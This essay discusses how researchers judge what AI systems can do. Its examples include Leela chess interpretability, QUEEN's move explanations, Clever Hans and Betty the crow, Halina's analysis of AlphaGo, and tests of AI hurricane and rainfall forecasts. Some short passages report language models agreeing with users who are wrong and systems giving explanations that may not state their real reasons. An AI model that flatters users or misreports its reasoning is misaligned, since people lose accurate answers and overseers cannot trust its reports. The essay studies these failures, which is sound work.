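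Leela's policy network is trained to imitate its own tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The network would therefore have learned the solution if these positions had come up in training, so the training objective did not cause the error. The network was presumably relying on a pattern that worked in the positions it trained on.

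Overall, the last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points over layer 13. Removing it would recover some brilliant sacrifices but lose many ordinary good moves.

### How outputs can understate a network

Most of the examples so far have been outputs that make a system look better than it is, but in forgotten puzzles a failure of performance hides some competence. Someone who saw only the network's chosen moves would conclude that it can't find a mate in two, even though an earlier layer had picked the right move, often with the help of look-ahead.

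In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. This seems to be even stronger evidence for the same point, but the comparison uses the positions after the moves. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, with a draw the most likely result, compared with 75.6% after the right move.

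In the mate in two, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen capture and 99.8% after it. So the 97.0% shows that the network can recognise a winning position one move later, not that one half of the network had already found the answer and the other half failed to use it.

Outputs can therefore also reveal some of the missing competence. An examiner could play each legal move and get the network's evaluation of the resulting position, without looking at its activations. Leela's tree search does this, and with enough search the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles. As with KataGo, a claim about what Leela can do has to specify how much search it had. The measurements inside the network also explain why Leela fails without search and provide a way to correct many of the failures.

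Sandmann and colleagues point to similar results in language models, where earlier layers can contain a correct answer that later layers replace when the prompt contains false examples or when the model agrees with a user who is wrong.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Looking inside a network can also reveal less structure than its outputs suggest. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than one general procedure. For 47 + 38, one rule might make answers between 80 and 90 more likely, while another does the same for answers ending in 5. The combination favours 85, the correct answer, even though neither rule computes the sum.

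By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, had learned a real algorithm. So we can't tell whether a network has learned a neat algorithm just from knowing that the task has one.

A competent system can use rules of thumb, as people do. Enough of them, well combined, can cover an enormous range of cases. But they may fail together on an unusual input, where a general procedure should keep working. Leela seems to have both, and in the forgotten puzzles a rule of thumb about safety overrides the general procedure.

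### Decodable information that may not be used

McGrath and colleagues are careful about what their probes can show. A probe for "the opponent's queen can be captured" might instead be detecting something that usually occurs with it, such as the queen being far from the opponent's other pieces. Testing on new positions won't expose this if the two also occur together in those positions.

Changing the position doesn't always separate them either. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so the experimenter can't remove the threat to the queen without changing something else. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may create a combination of activations that no real position produces, and the network's response may then not mean much.

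Cruz's probes could read the squares of the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had almost no effect when they differed from the player's own squares. The network may not use that information, or it may use it in a spread-out way that patching one square can't detect. A negative result from ablation is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may take over from the ablated part. That is why zeroing a second head's weight raised Sandmann and colleagues' figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

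### From some positions to all the others

An experiment can show that a network uses a mechanism, but only for the positions tested. Cruz found that the attention head in layer 12 matters much more when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than when the reply lands elsewhere. In Jenner and colleagues' selection, the first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The average effects in the filtered puzzles therefore overstate how much this head contributes to chess puzzles in general, and overstate even more how much it contributes to ordinary positions with no combination to find.

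If Wu is right about how KataGo counts liberties, a researcher who found that method inside the network and confirmed it on ordinary positions might have reported that KataGo understands liberties. Only a position with a large ring, or a careful study of how the method handles loops, would have revealed the flaw.

Process-based methods therefore need well-chosen inputs as much as output-based ones do, but their advantage is that they can help researchers choose those inputs. For example, a ring is an obvious test for anyone who shares Wu's suspicion.

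### Explanations of moves

A program's written explanation of why it chose a move is another output, and a system can learn to write convincing explanations without describing how it reached its choice.

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a Leela chess network to a small language model, which can read the chess network's activations as it writes. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to generate explanations of 15,000 positions, discarded those with illegal moves or mistakes, and trained the model on the rest.

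After that, QUEEN learned mostly from its own analysis. For each position, it explained the positions after three promising moves, and another language model combined these into an explanation of why one move was best. The researchers used Stockfish to filter out bad lines and trained QUEEN on the rest. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess.

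Each explanation contains a recommended move, the expected line of play, and a passage of prose. In one example, QUEEN recommends promoting a pawn to a queen with check. White's king takes the new queen, and Black's king then takes a rook. The researchers tested the three parts separately.

- For the move, each model played 32 games against engines of different strengths.
- For the line, they used 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions, and counted how many lines contained no mistake. A mistake was a move that lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice.
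- For the prose, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. One of its grades was for whether they used chess concepts correctly and avoided false statements.

The middle two columns are for the ordinary positions.

| Model | Elo rating | First move without a mistake | Whole line without a mistake | Grade for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
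| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |

QUEEN found the best moves but got the lowest grade for describing them. In about 30% of the ordinary positions, it recommended a sound move but supported it with a line containing a mistake. Bhaskar and colleagues think that false descriptions of tactics can remain after the explanations are combined, because the Stockfish filter checks only the moves.

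The grades are the weakest of these measurements because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own explanations as well as the others. But a bias towards itself would not account for Gemini's explanations also scoring higher than QUEEN's. Fluency did not indicate chess skill: C1-4B, the chess-trained language model that KinGPT outscored on themed puzzles, got 4.94 out of 5 for fluency but lost all 32 of its games.

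All these tests measure whether an explanation is good chess, not whether it gives the system's actual reasons. Bhaskar and colleagues did check whether QUEEN was copying the Leela network's preferred move and then attaching a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. But a system can choose its own move and still make up the reason afterwards.

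A better check would adapt the test that Harding and Sharadin suggest. If QUEEN seems to recommend a move because it attacks an undefended rook, the examiner can defend the rook and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, and the move has no other merit, the undefended rook was probably not the reason. Researchers could then use patching to look for the actual reason.

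## Comparison with how people and animals solve problems

Probes and patching can show how a network arrives at a move. Judging how far this resembles human thought also requires knowing how people choose moves, which psychologists have studied in chess players since the 1940s. Research on animals helps too, because animals cannot explain how they solve problems and researchers have had to find other ways to test them.

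### Practice and search

Halina cites an estimate that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had trained on at least 100 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for 40 years would finish about 146,000. Even that is generous, because a serious game of Go often takes more than an hour, and *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* puts the practice needed for mastery at tens of thousands of hours.

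People evidently learn much more from each game they play than AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, while a Go student also starts with proverbs, standard sequences and commentaries that other players have worked out over about 3,000 years. Part of the gap therefore reflects what people learn from other players' games.

Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million chess positions a second, whereas people consider very few. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players ranging from ordinary club players to six grandmasters to think aloud while choosing a move, and found that even the grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, the stronger and weaker players considered similar numbers of moves, but the strongest turned to the good moves sooner.

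Later studies found that stronger players do search more in very complex positions, with counts sometimes ten times as high as in earlier research. These counts are still tiny compared with Deep Blue's, but not compared with those of KataGo, which is already superhuman with about 64 simulations per move. The amount of search is therefore a poor way to distinguish human play from that of the newest programs, although KataGo needed an enormous amount of search during training to become that good.

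### What chess masters remember

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon let three players, ranging from a novice to a master, look at a chess position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. In tests of this kind, novices correctly place about a third of the pieces, and players just below master level about 72%. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, everyone recalled only three or four.

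Chase and Simon argued that experts have ordinary memories but recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. A castled king with its pawns might take up one place in memory instead of five. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. The claim about random positions was slightly too strong. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled the evidence and found that experts keep some advantage, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

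Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, repeated much of the original study with 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted pieces as a chunk if someone recalled them together on two successive attempts. Among the rated players, stronger ones tended to have larger chunks.

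Chunks also guide search, since some come with knowledge of which moves are likely to be good. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* defends this view against a critic who put more weight on calculation. AlphaGo's policy network works in much the same way, guiding which moves the tree search explores first.

The patterns people store may not be very abstract. Players recall a position less well if it is a mirror image of a normal one, which suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares. Program A's rule about the sixteenth line from the left is similarly tied to a location. Gong and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether experts also store more abstract relations between pieces.

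Human expertise is also narrower than people tend to assume. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in certain openings. In positions from other openings, a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master.

A Go master is still very strong on a 21 × 21 board, while AlphaGo cannot accept a board of that size. People also give their patterns names, such as "fork" or "eye". Probes can find information in AlphaZero that matches many of these concepts, but AlphaZero can't discuss them. People can learn a new rule from a single sentence because they can discuss such concepts.

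### Clever Hans

Comparative psychologists study how different species learn and solve problems. Since an animal can't say how it found an answer, they look for situations in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. Their standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904 for answering questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, count and do arithmetic.

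In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes a test in which he alternated between questions whose answers the questioner knew and questions whose answers nobody present knew. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have worked out the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
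|---|---|---|
| Reading a number from a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he couldn't. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily a control can fail. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeped round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these 39 as tests in which Hans could not see, which would have made Hans right about half the time without visible help.

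Questioners had been helping Hans with tiny movements they didn't know they were making. They leaned forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Activation patching similarly tests a suspected cause inside a model by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

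Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was remarkably good at reading people's unintended cues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the case to argue that a correct output does not reveal how a system produced it. Similarly, an Atari agent won at Pong by watching its opponent's paddle. In both cases, one well-chosen change showed what the performance depended on. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies are still published without proper controls against accidental cues.

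### Betty the crow

In 2002, researchers at Oxford gave a New Caledonian crow named Betty a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one for lifting a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and got the food. She had never handled wire before, and the episode became a textbook example of insight in animals.

Researchers already knew that wild crows of this species cut hooked tools from forked twigs, but nobody had seen them bend anything. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the birds bent the stems. One wedged its tool upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire. Betty had grown up in the wild before her capture, so she may have been following a routine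 she already had.

This weakens the evidence for insight but does not refute it. Making a familiar tool from a new material still counts as innovation by the definition in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*. Betty also later developed new ways of bending aluminium strips, and straightened some that were too curved. However, Halina notes that Betty sometimes modified one end of a tool and then tried to use the other end.

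Rutz and colleagues point out that the original study lacked a simple control task in which Betty did not need to bend the wire. If she had bent it anyway, habit would have been the better explanation. They consider rooks a stronger case, because rooks have also made hooks from wire but are not known to use foraging tools in the wild.

### Halina's analysis of AlphaGo

Halina asks whether AlphaGo would count as insightful by the standards that researchers apply to animals like Betty. Psychologists in this field define insight as reaching a complete solution suddenly, without trial and error. Some ravens, for example, can haul up food on a long string at the first attempt, by pulling up a length, standing on it and pulling again. Halina's argument runs as follows:

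1. Researchers regularly name two capacities behind insight. One is mental scenario building, or trying out actions in the head. The other is domain-general understanding, a grasp of properties such as rigidity that applies to objects and situations beyond the ones where the animal learned it.
2. AlphaGo's tree search is a form of scenario building. It tries out moves before committing to any, can reject a move that looked promising, and can explore moves that training did not favour.
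3. AlphaGo lacks domain-general understanding. Everything it has learned concerns standard Go, so it cannot successfully play variants that people pick up easily. Halina's examples are Tibetan Go, with its bonus for the corners, and the Korean variant bangneki, in which the loser pays a fixed sum for every ten points of the losing margin.
4. AlphaGo therefore does not solve problems through insight as animals do.
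5. It has nevertheless changed how people conceive of Go. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls this kind of change transformational creativity, so such creativity does not require domain-general understanding.

### Does search resemble imagination?

The case for step 2 is fairly good, because a crow that pictures pulling the string and a program that simulates a move both learn something about an action without taking it. Halina borrows a term from Dennett, who called organisms that test their ideas internally "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher Karl Popper.

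But Deep Blue also tried moves internally and rejected the bad ones, as even a simple noughts and crosses program can. If all these programs count as building scenarios, the standard is very easy for a game program to meet, and meeting it is little evidence of intelligence. Halina could reply that AlphaGo's search is selective, as human search is, and this does distinguish it from the simplest programs.

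AlphaGo's designers gave it the rules, so when it simulates a move it always knows exactly what the board will look like afterwards, whereas a crow has to predict how a string or a wire will behave, and may be wrong. Much of an animal's achievement may lie in having a usable model of the world at all.

Scenario building may not require an explicit search. Leela's policy network looks ahead to some extent without one, so anyone who accepts tree search as scenario building should presumably accept that the network does some too.

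The part of the definition about trial and error is a bigger problem, because AlphaGo's 100 million games were trial and error on a huge scale. A comparative psychologist would normally rule out an animal with so much experience of similar problems, because the test is supposed to be new to it. Nearly every position that a well-practised player meets after the opening is new, so the novelty of the exact position before move 37 is a weak defence of AlphaGo.

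### Does Tibetan Go show what is missing?

Halina supports the claim about variants by citing a 2017 paper by Lake and colleagues, not an experiment on AlphaGo. The claim is very likely true of the networks, which have no input for a corner bonus and never trained with one. It is less certain for the search. Half of each evaluation came from quick games played to the end, and an engineer could change how those games are scored. AlphaGo would then probably hold the corners somewhat more often, although its networks would still favour moves suited to ordinary Go.

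The comparison with people is also a little unfair to AlphaGo, which can't be told the new rule in words as a human player can. A crow couldn't learn Tibetan Go either, but nobody takes that as evidence that it lacks insight into problems involving string.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is better evidence for Halina's conclusion, even though it concerns a different program. Liberties in Go, roughly like rigidity in tool-making, are a general property that matters in almost every situation. KataGo misjudges them in large rings under the ordinary rules, so the failure can't be explained by an unfamiliar game.

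### Does insight need to be general?

When a grandmaster suddenly sees a winning sacrifice, most people would call it insight, even though the knowledge behind it may be useless outside chess. It would be odd to withdraw the word after learning that the grandmaster plays Go badly. This suggests that Halina's requirement is too strict as a definition of insight.

Generality may matter more as evidence of how a problem was solved. Researchers give animals unfamiliar problems because these are hard to solve with a learned or inherited routine. The question about Betty arose because nobody knew enough about her species' habits. AlphaGo's designers know what it trained on and can record its search, so they have less need to infer its process from success in a new setting.

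Halina sets this requirement because general knowledge helps to overcome functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few think of tacking up the box as a shelf, because they see it as a container. Someone who thinks of the box as a rigid object is more likely to find this solution.

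AlphaGo avoided a similar fixedness in a different way. Go players learn that "the second line is the route to defeat", and may stop considering moves there. AlphaGo sometimes crawls along the second line for many moves, a sequence that players now call the giant crawl. It explored without the proverb, which worked at least as well here as understanding why the proverb usually holds. This supports Halina's more careful conclusion that AlphaGo's process differs from an animal's, rather than the stronger claim that AlphaGo lacks creativity altogether.

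### Did AlphaGo change Go?

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check the last step of the argument by measuring how much the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, they placed extra stones at random and used KataGo to see which groups and contested areas changed hands together. They put the results into a matrix of mutual influence and took its largest eigenvalue as the position's "strategic tension". A high value means that one move can affect several fights at once.

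Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, the tension in professionals' games has been closer to that in Leela Zero's. That fits Halina's claim, but the rise began around 2008, soon after earlier Go programs had started to improve quickly, so AlphaGo probably accelerated a change that was already under way.

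People deserve at least some of the credit for the new concepts in Go. Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group shares, so the transformation took place among Go players. AlphaGo supplied moves, and people worked out what the moves implied and gave them names. The telescope also transformed astronomy, but people don't call it creative. AlphaGo has a better claim to creativity than a telescope because it found the moves itself.

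### Firestone's rules for a fair comparison

Developmental psychologists have long known that a subject can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float unsupported, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* draws three rules from research that allowed for such limitations in machines, mostly image classifiers.

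- *Give the machine human limits.* Changes to an image that people can't see may cause a classifier to mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues required such changes to work on networks that viewed images through a model of the human retina. The altered cat then had visibly doglike features, and people who glimpsed it also tended to call it a dog.
- *Give people the machine's limits.* Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
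- *Fit the task to each.* People recognise a small patch of a photograph until it shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches that suited the networks, the networks failed just as suddenly.

Some differences between people and AI systems remain even when the two are compared fairly. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at telling whether the shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

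For Go, the first rule suggests limiting KataGo to about as many continuations as a person considers. It is still superhuman under that limit, so its strength doesn't depend on calculating more than people do during the game. The second rule suggests asking people to play Tibetan Go without telling them about the corners, showing them only who won. They would probably adapt much more slowly. Positions with large rings already satisfy the third rule fairly well, because both sides know the game and the network can read the board.

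### The human way is not the only way

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against two mistakes in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, one of which is auxiliary oversight. This means taking every failure as proof that a competence is missing, when something else may have caused the failure. For instance, asking a language model which of two sentences is grammatical can make it look less competent than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. They also describe cases in which one process inside a network disrupts another, which fits Leela's forgotten puzzles well.

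Mechanistic chauvinism is the mistake of dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. If a network learns a general procedure for addition that differs from the one taught in schools, it can still add. Millière and Rathkopf would judge the network's competence by how general and flexible the procedure is.

On this view, playing unlike a human doesn't count against AlphaGo, but KataGo's failure to handle ring-shaped groups of stones does count against it, because that failure is a lack of generality.

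Evaluators can also compare machines with an idealised person. The philosopher Cameron Buckner called this anthropofabulation, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens many comparisons between people and neural networks. Betty's hook-bending task, for example, looks easy, but *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children fail it up to the age of five, and most succeed only at eight. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* therefore recommends testing people on the same tasks as machines, in the same form, before using human performance as a standard.

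### General-purpose models in 2026

The contrast in transfer, which matters most to Halina, no longer holds for AI in general. A language model can read the rule about corners in Tibetan Go and discuss what it implies. GPT-6 Astra can also work out unfamiliar games without instructions, as its results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But such models are not always strong at the games they can follow. At chess, GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker than specialised networks that play without search.

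These models still need far more practice than people do, at least in training, since they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they no longer need millions of attempts at each new game. The amount they calculate depends on how long they may reason before answering, so it is hard to give one figure to compare with de Groot's hundred continuations.

Unlike crows, general-purpose models use named concepts fluently and can explain themselves. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that they differ from animals in memory, training history and embodiment, and that system instructions or access to tools can substantially change how they appear to think. It concludes that psychologists cannot apply human tests directly to these models. According to *CogGym* (2026), how closely their behaviour matches that of people is still disputed.

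A model's fluent explanation may not give its real reasons, so tests designed for animals are still useful. *CheeseBench* (2026) adapts published experiments on rodents for language models. The models get no instructions for the task and have to learn from rewards alone, as a rat would.

The Clever Hans problem also takes a new form with language models, because a prompt can give away the answer its writer expects. The models sometimes agree with a user who is wrong, much as Hans kept tapping until Pfungst moved. Pfungst's remedy of having someone who doesn't know the answers ask the questions would still work for prompts.

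## Weather forecasts, protein structures and mathematical proofs

How fast people can check a system's outputs makes a large difference to what they can conclude about the system. Pfungst could check Clever Hans's sums in his head, and a chess server scores a game as soon as it ends. In other fields, checking can be slow or expensive. Nobody can check a hurricane forecast for Friday until Friday, and confirming a predicted protein structure can take a laboratory months. A mathematical proof is much easier to check if it is written so that a computer can verify every step.

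### Hurricane forecasts

A traditional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. An AI weather model learns from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later, then runs again on its own prediction to forecast further ahead. Because it is trained only to minimise forecast errors, it is a specialised optimiser in the same sense as a Go program.

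*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. The model produces an ensemble, a set of 50 or more forecasts that differ slightly. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the average of these forecasts was 230 km from the storm's true position five days ahead, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. DeepMind retrained the model for each test year on earlier years only, so the model can't have memorised the test storms.

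The model also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Rapid intensification is rare, so a program that never predicted it would usually be right. Alet and colleagues therefore divide the number of correct warnings by the number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events combined. For example, ten correct warnings, five false alarms and five misses would give 0.5. The model scored about 0.5, while leading operational models scored just under 0.3.

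The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a preliminary comparison for the 2025 season in which DeepMind's model beat those forecasts. It was also the best of the models compared at predicting both the paths and the strength of storms.

Official forecasts aren't an independent standard for judging the model, because the forecasters see its output before writing their own. By October 2026, they were following it closely. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that they shaped their predictions for Hurricane Isaias to match the model's. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional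 models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. The official forecast was right too, but because it followed the model, it adds little evidence of the model's competence.

Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that both the center's science officer and DeepMind warned against judging the model on a single storm. Forecasts of the same storm issued six hours apart tend to succeed or fail together, so thirty good forecasts of Isaias are closer to one success than to thirty. Even a full season is a fairly small sample, and the 2025 comparison that Jacobs describes covered only 13 storms. The gap in that comparison was very large, though. DeepMind's model had an average error of 165 nautical miles at five days, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model.

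These records are a good guide to next season if its storms resemble past ones, but a much poorer guide to a storm stronger than any in the training data.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Researchers can approximate a test on an unprecedented storm by removing similar past storms from a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that took relatively little computing power to train. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5 data, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above on the five-category hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

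The researchers prepared five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They then tested all 25 networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About as good |
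| All tropical storms of Category 3 to 5, also about a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such storms in the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Such storms in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The random removal shows that the networks in the third row didn't fail for lack of data in general. Given a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 mph in a day, every forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then recovering slowly. Someone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker storm.

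The usual scores did not show this. The networks trained without strong tropical storms forecast global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms as well as the others did. They resemble Program A, whose results on a standard Go board looked as good as Program B's.

The last two rows are more encouraging, since a network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to those in another, provided the storms worked in a similar way. Deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, which draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than warm, moist air, did not help, though the third training set still contained plenty of them.

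Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet. Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. The two positions are compatible because a storm can be rare without being unprecedented. In 2025, DeepMind's model gave forecasters confidence, about three days ahead, that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly before it hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. The forecast was impressive, but the model had trained on earlier Category 5 storms.

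### Record rainfall in Dubai

A forecast can appear to go beyond a model's training data when it does not. In April 2024, the area around Dubai got 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The maximum for that area in the training data of DeepMind's earlier model GraphCast was 33 mm, yet GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, suspected that the network had learned from similar storms elsewhere, some of them even wetter. They trained GraphCast further on data altered so that such storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The new version still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. Its global accuracy hardly changed.

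This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned about rain in other places, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data hid the heaviest rain and also trained the network to predict only 30 mm from storms with enough moisture for 60 mm, which could cause errors even in a system capable of extrapolating. Removing the storms altogether, as in the FourCastNet experiment, avoids this problem.

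Sun and colleagues also found that GraphCast underestimated rainfall in the five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023. Each produced more than 90 mm in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm. A lack of examples may not be the only cause, because the researchers think the network's tendency to smooth out small features also contributed.

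### Disturbing a model's atmosphere

Another way to test an AI weather model is to give it a disturbance whose effects are well understood. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day, and first had to stop the model from changing it:

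*x*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*x*(*t*)) − (*N*(*x̄*) − *x̄*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at step *t*, *N* is the model and *x̄* is the seasonal average. The term in brackets is the change the model would make to the average by itself. Once this is subtracted, an atmosphere that starts at *x̄* stays there, so any change must come from the disturbance the researchers add.

In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure surface over part of the North Pacific but left the winds unchanged. Physically, air should start to flow towards the low and then turn clockwise because the Earth rotates, until it blows around the low instead of into it. In the model, the wind reached about 5 metres per second after an hour and about 10 after three hours, turning as it sped up. After six hours, it was blowing nearly parallel to the lines of equal height.

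They also placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Systems less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes and followed a realistic path northwest. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a system that had intensified rapidly now decayed.

In all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments, the effects of the disturbance spread outwards at plausible speeds. The researchers had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the model's training prevents that. The plausible spread is strong evidence that the model does not merely recall similar weather maps. But the comparisons with theory were mostly qualitative, and the researchers did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

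More recent models have also learned relationships that their training didn't directly reward. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a DeepMind model trained by scoring each quantity at each location separately. Storms with lower pressure usually have stronger winds, and the rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. FGN also predicted storm positions better than the European ensemble for about 90% of the 41 compared, although its peak winds were too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues add that a realistic correlation doesn't establish which mechanism the model learned.

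FourCastNet failed a stricter check of this kind, which tests whether wind speed, the storm's curvature and the pressure gradient balance as they do around a real hurricane. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance, even in the version trained on every storm. That version forecast Category 5 storms much better than the one trained without strong storms, but its winds and pressures were no more consistent with each other.

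### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows very quickly at first, and the smaller it is, the faster it grows. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small errors in Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version grow at the same modest rate whatever their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four newer ensemble models also reproduce the fast early growth poorly, though the tests covered only one starting date.

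Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. This should be close to impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information, and small errors grow rapidly when the physical equations are run backwards. Yet one network's predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart.

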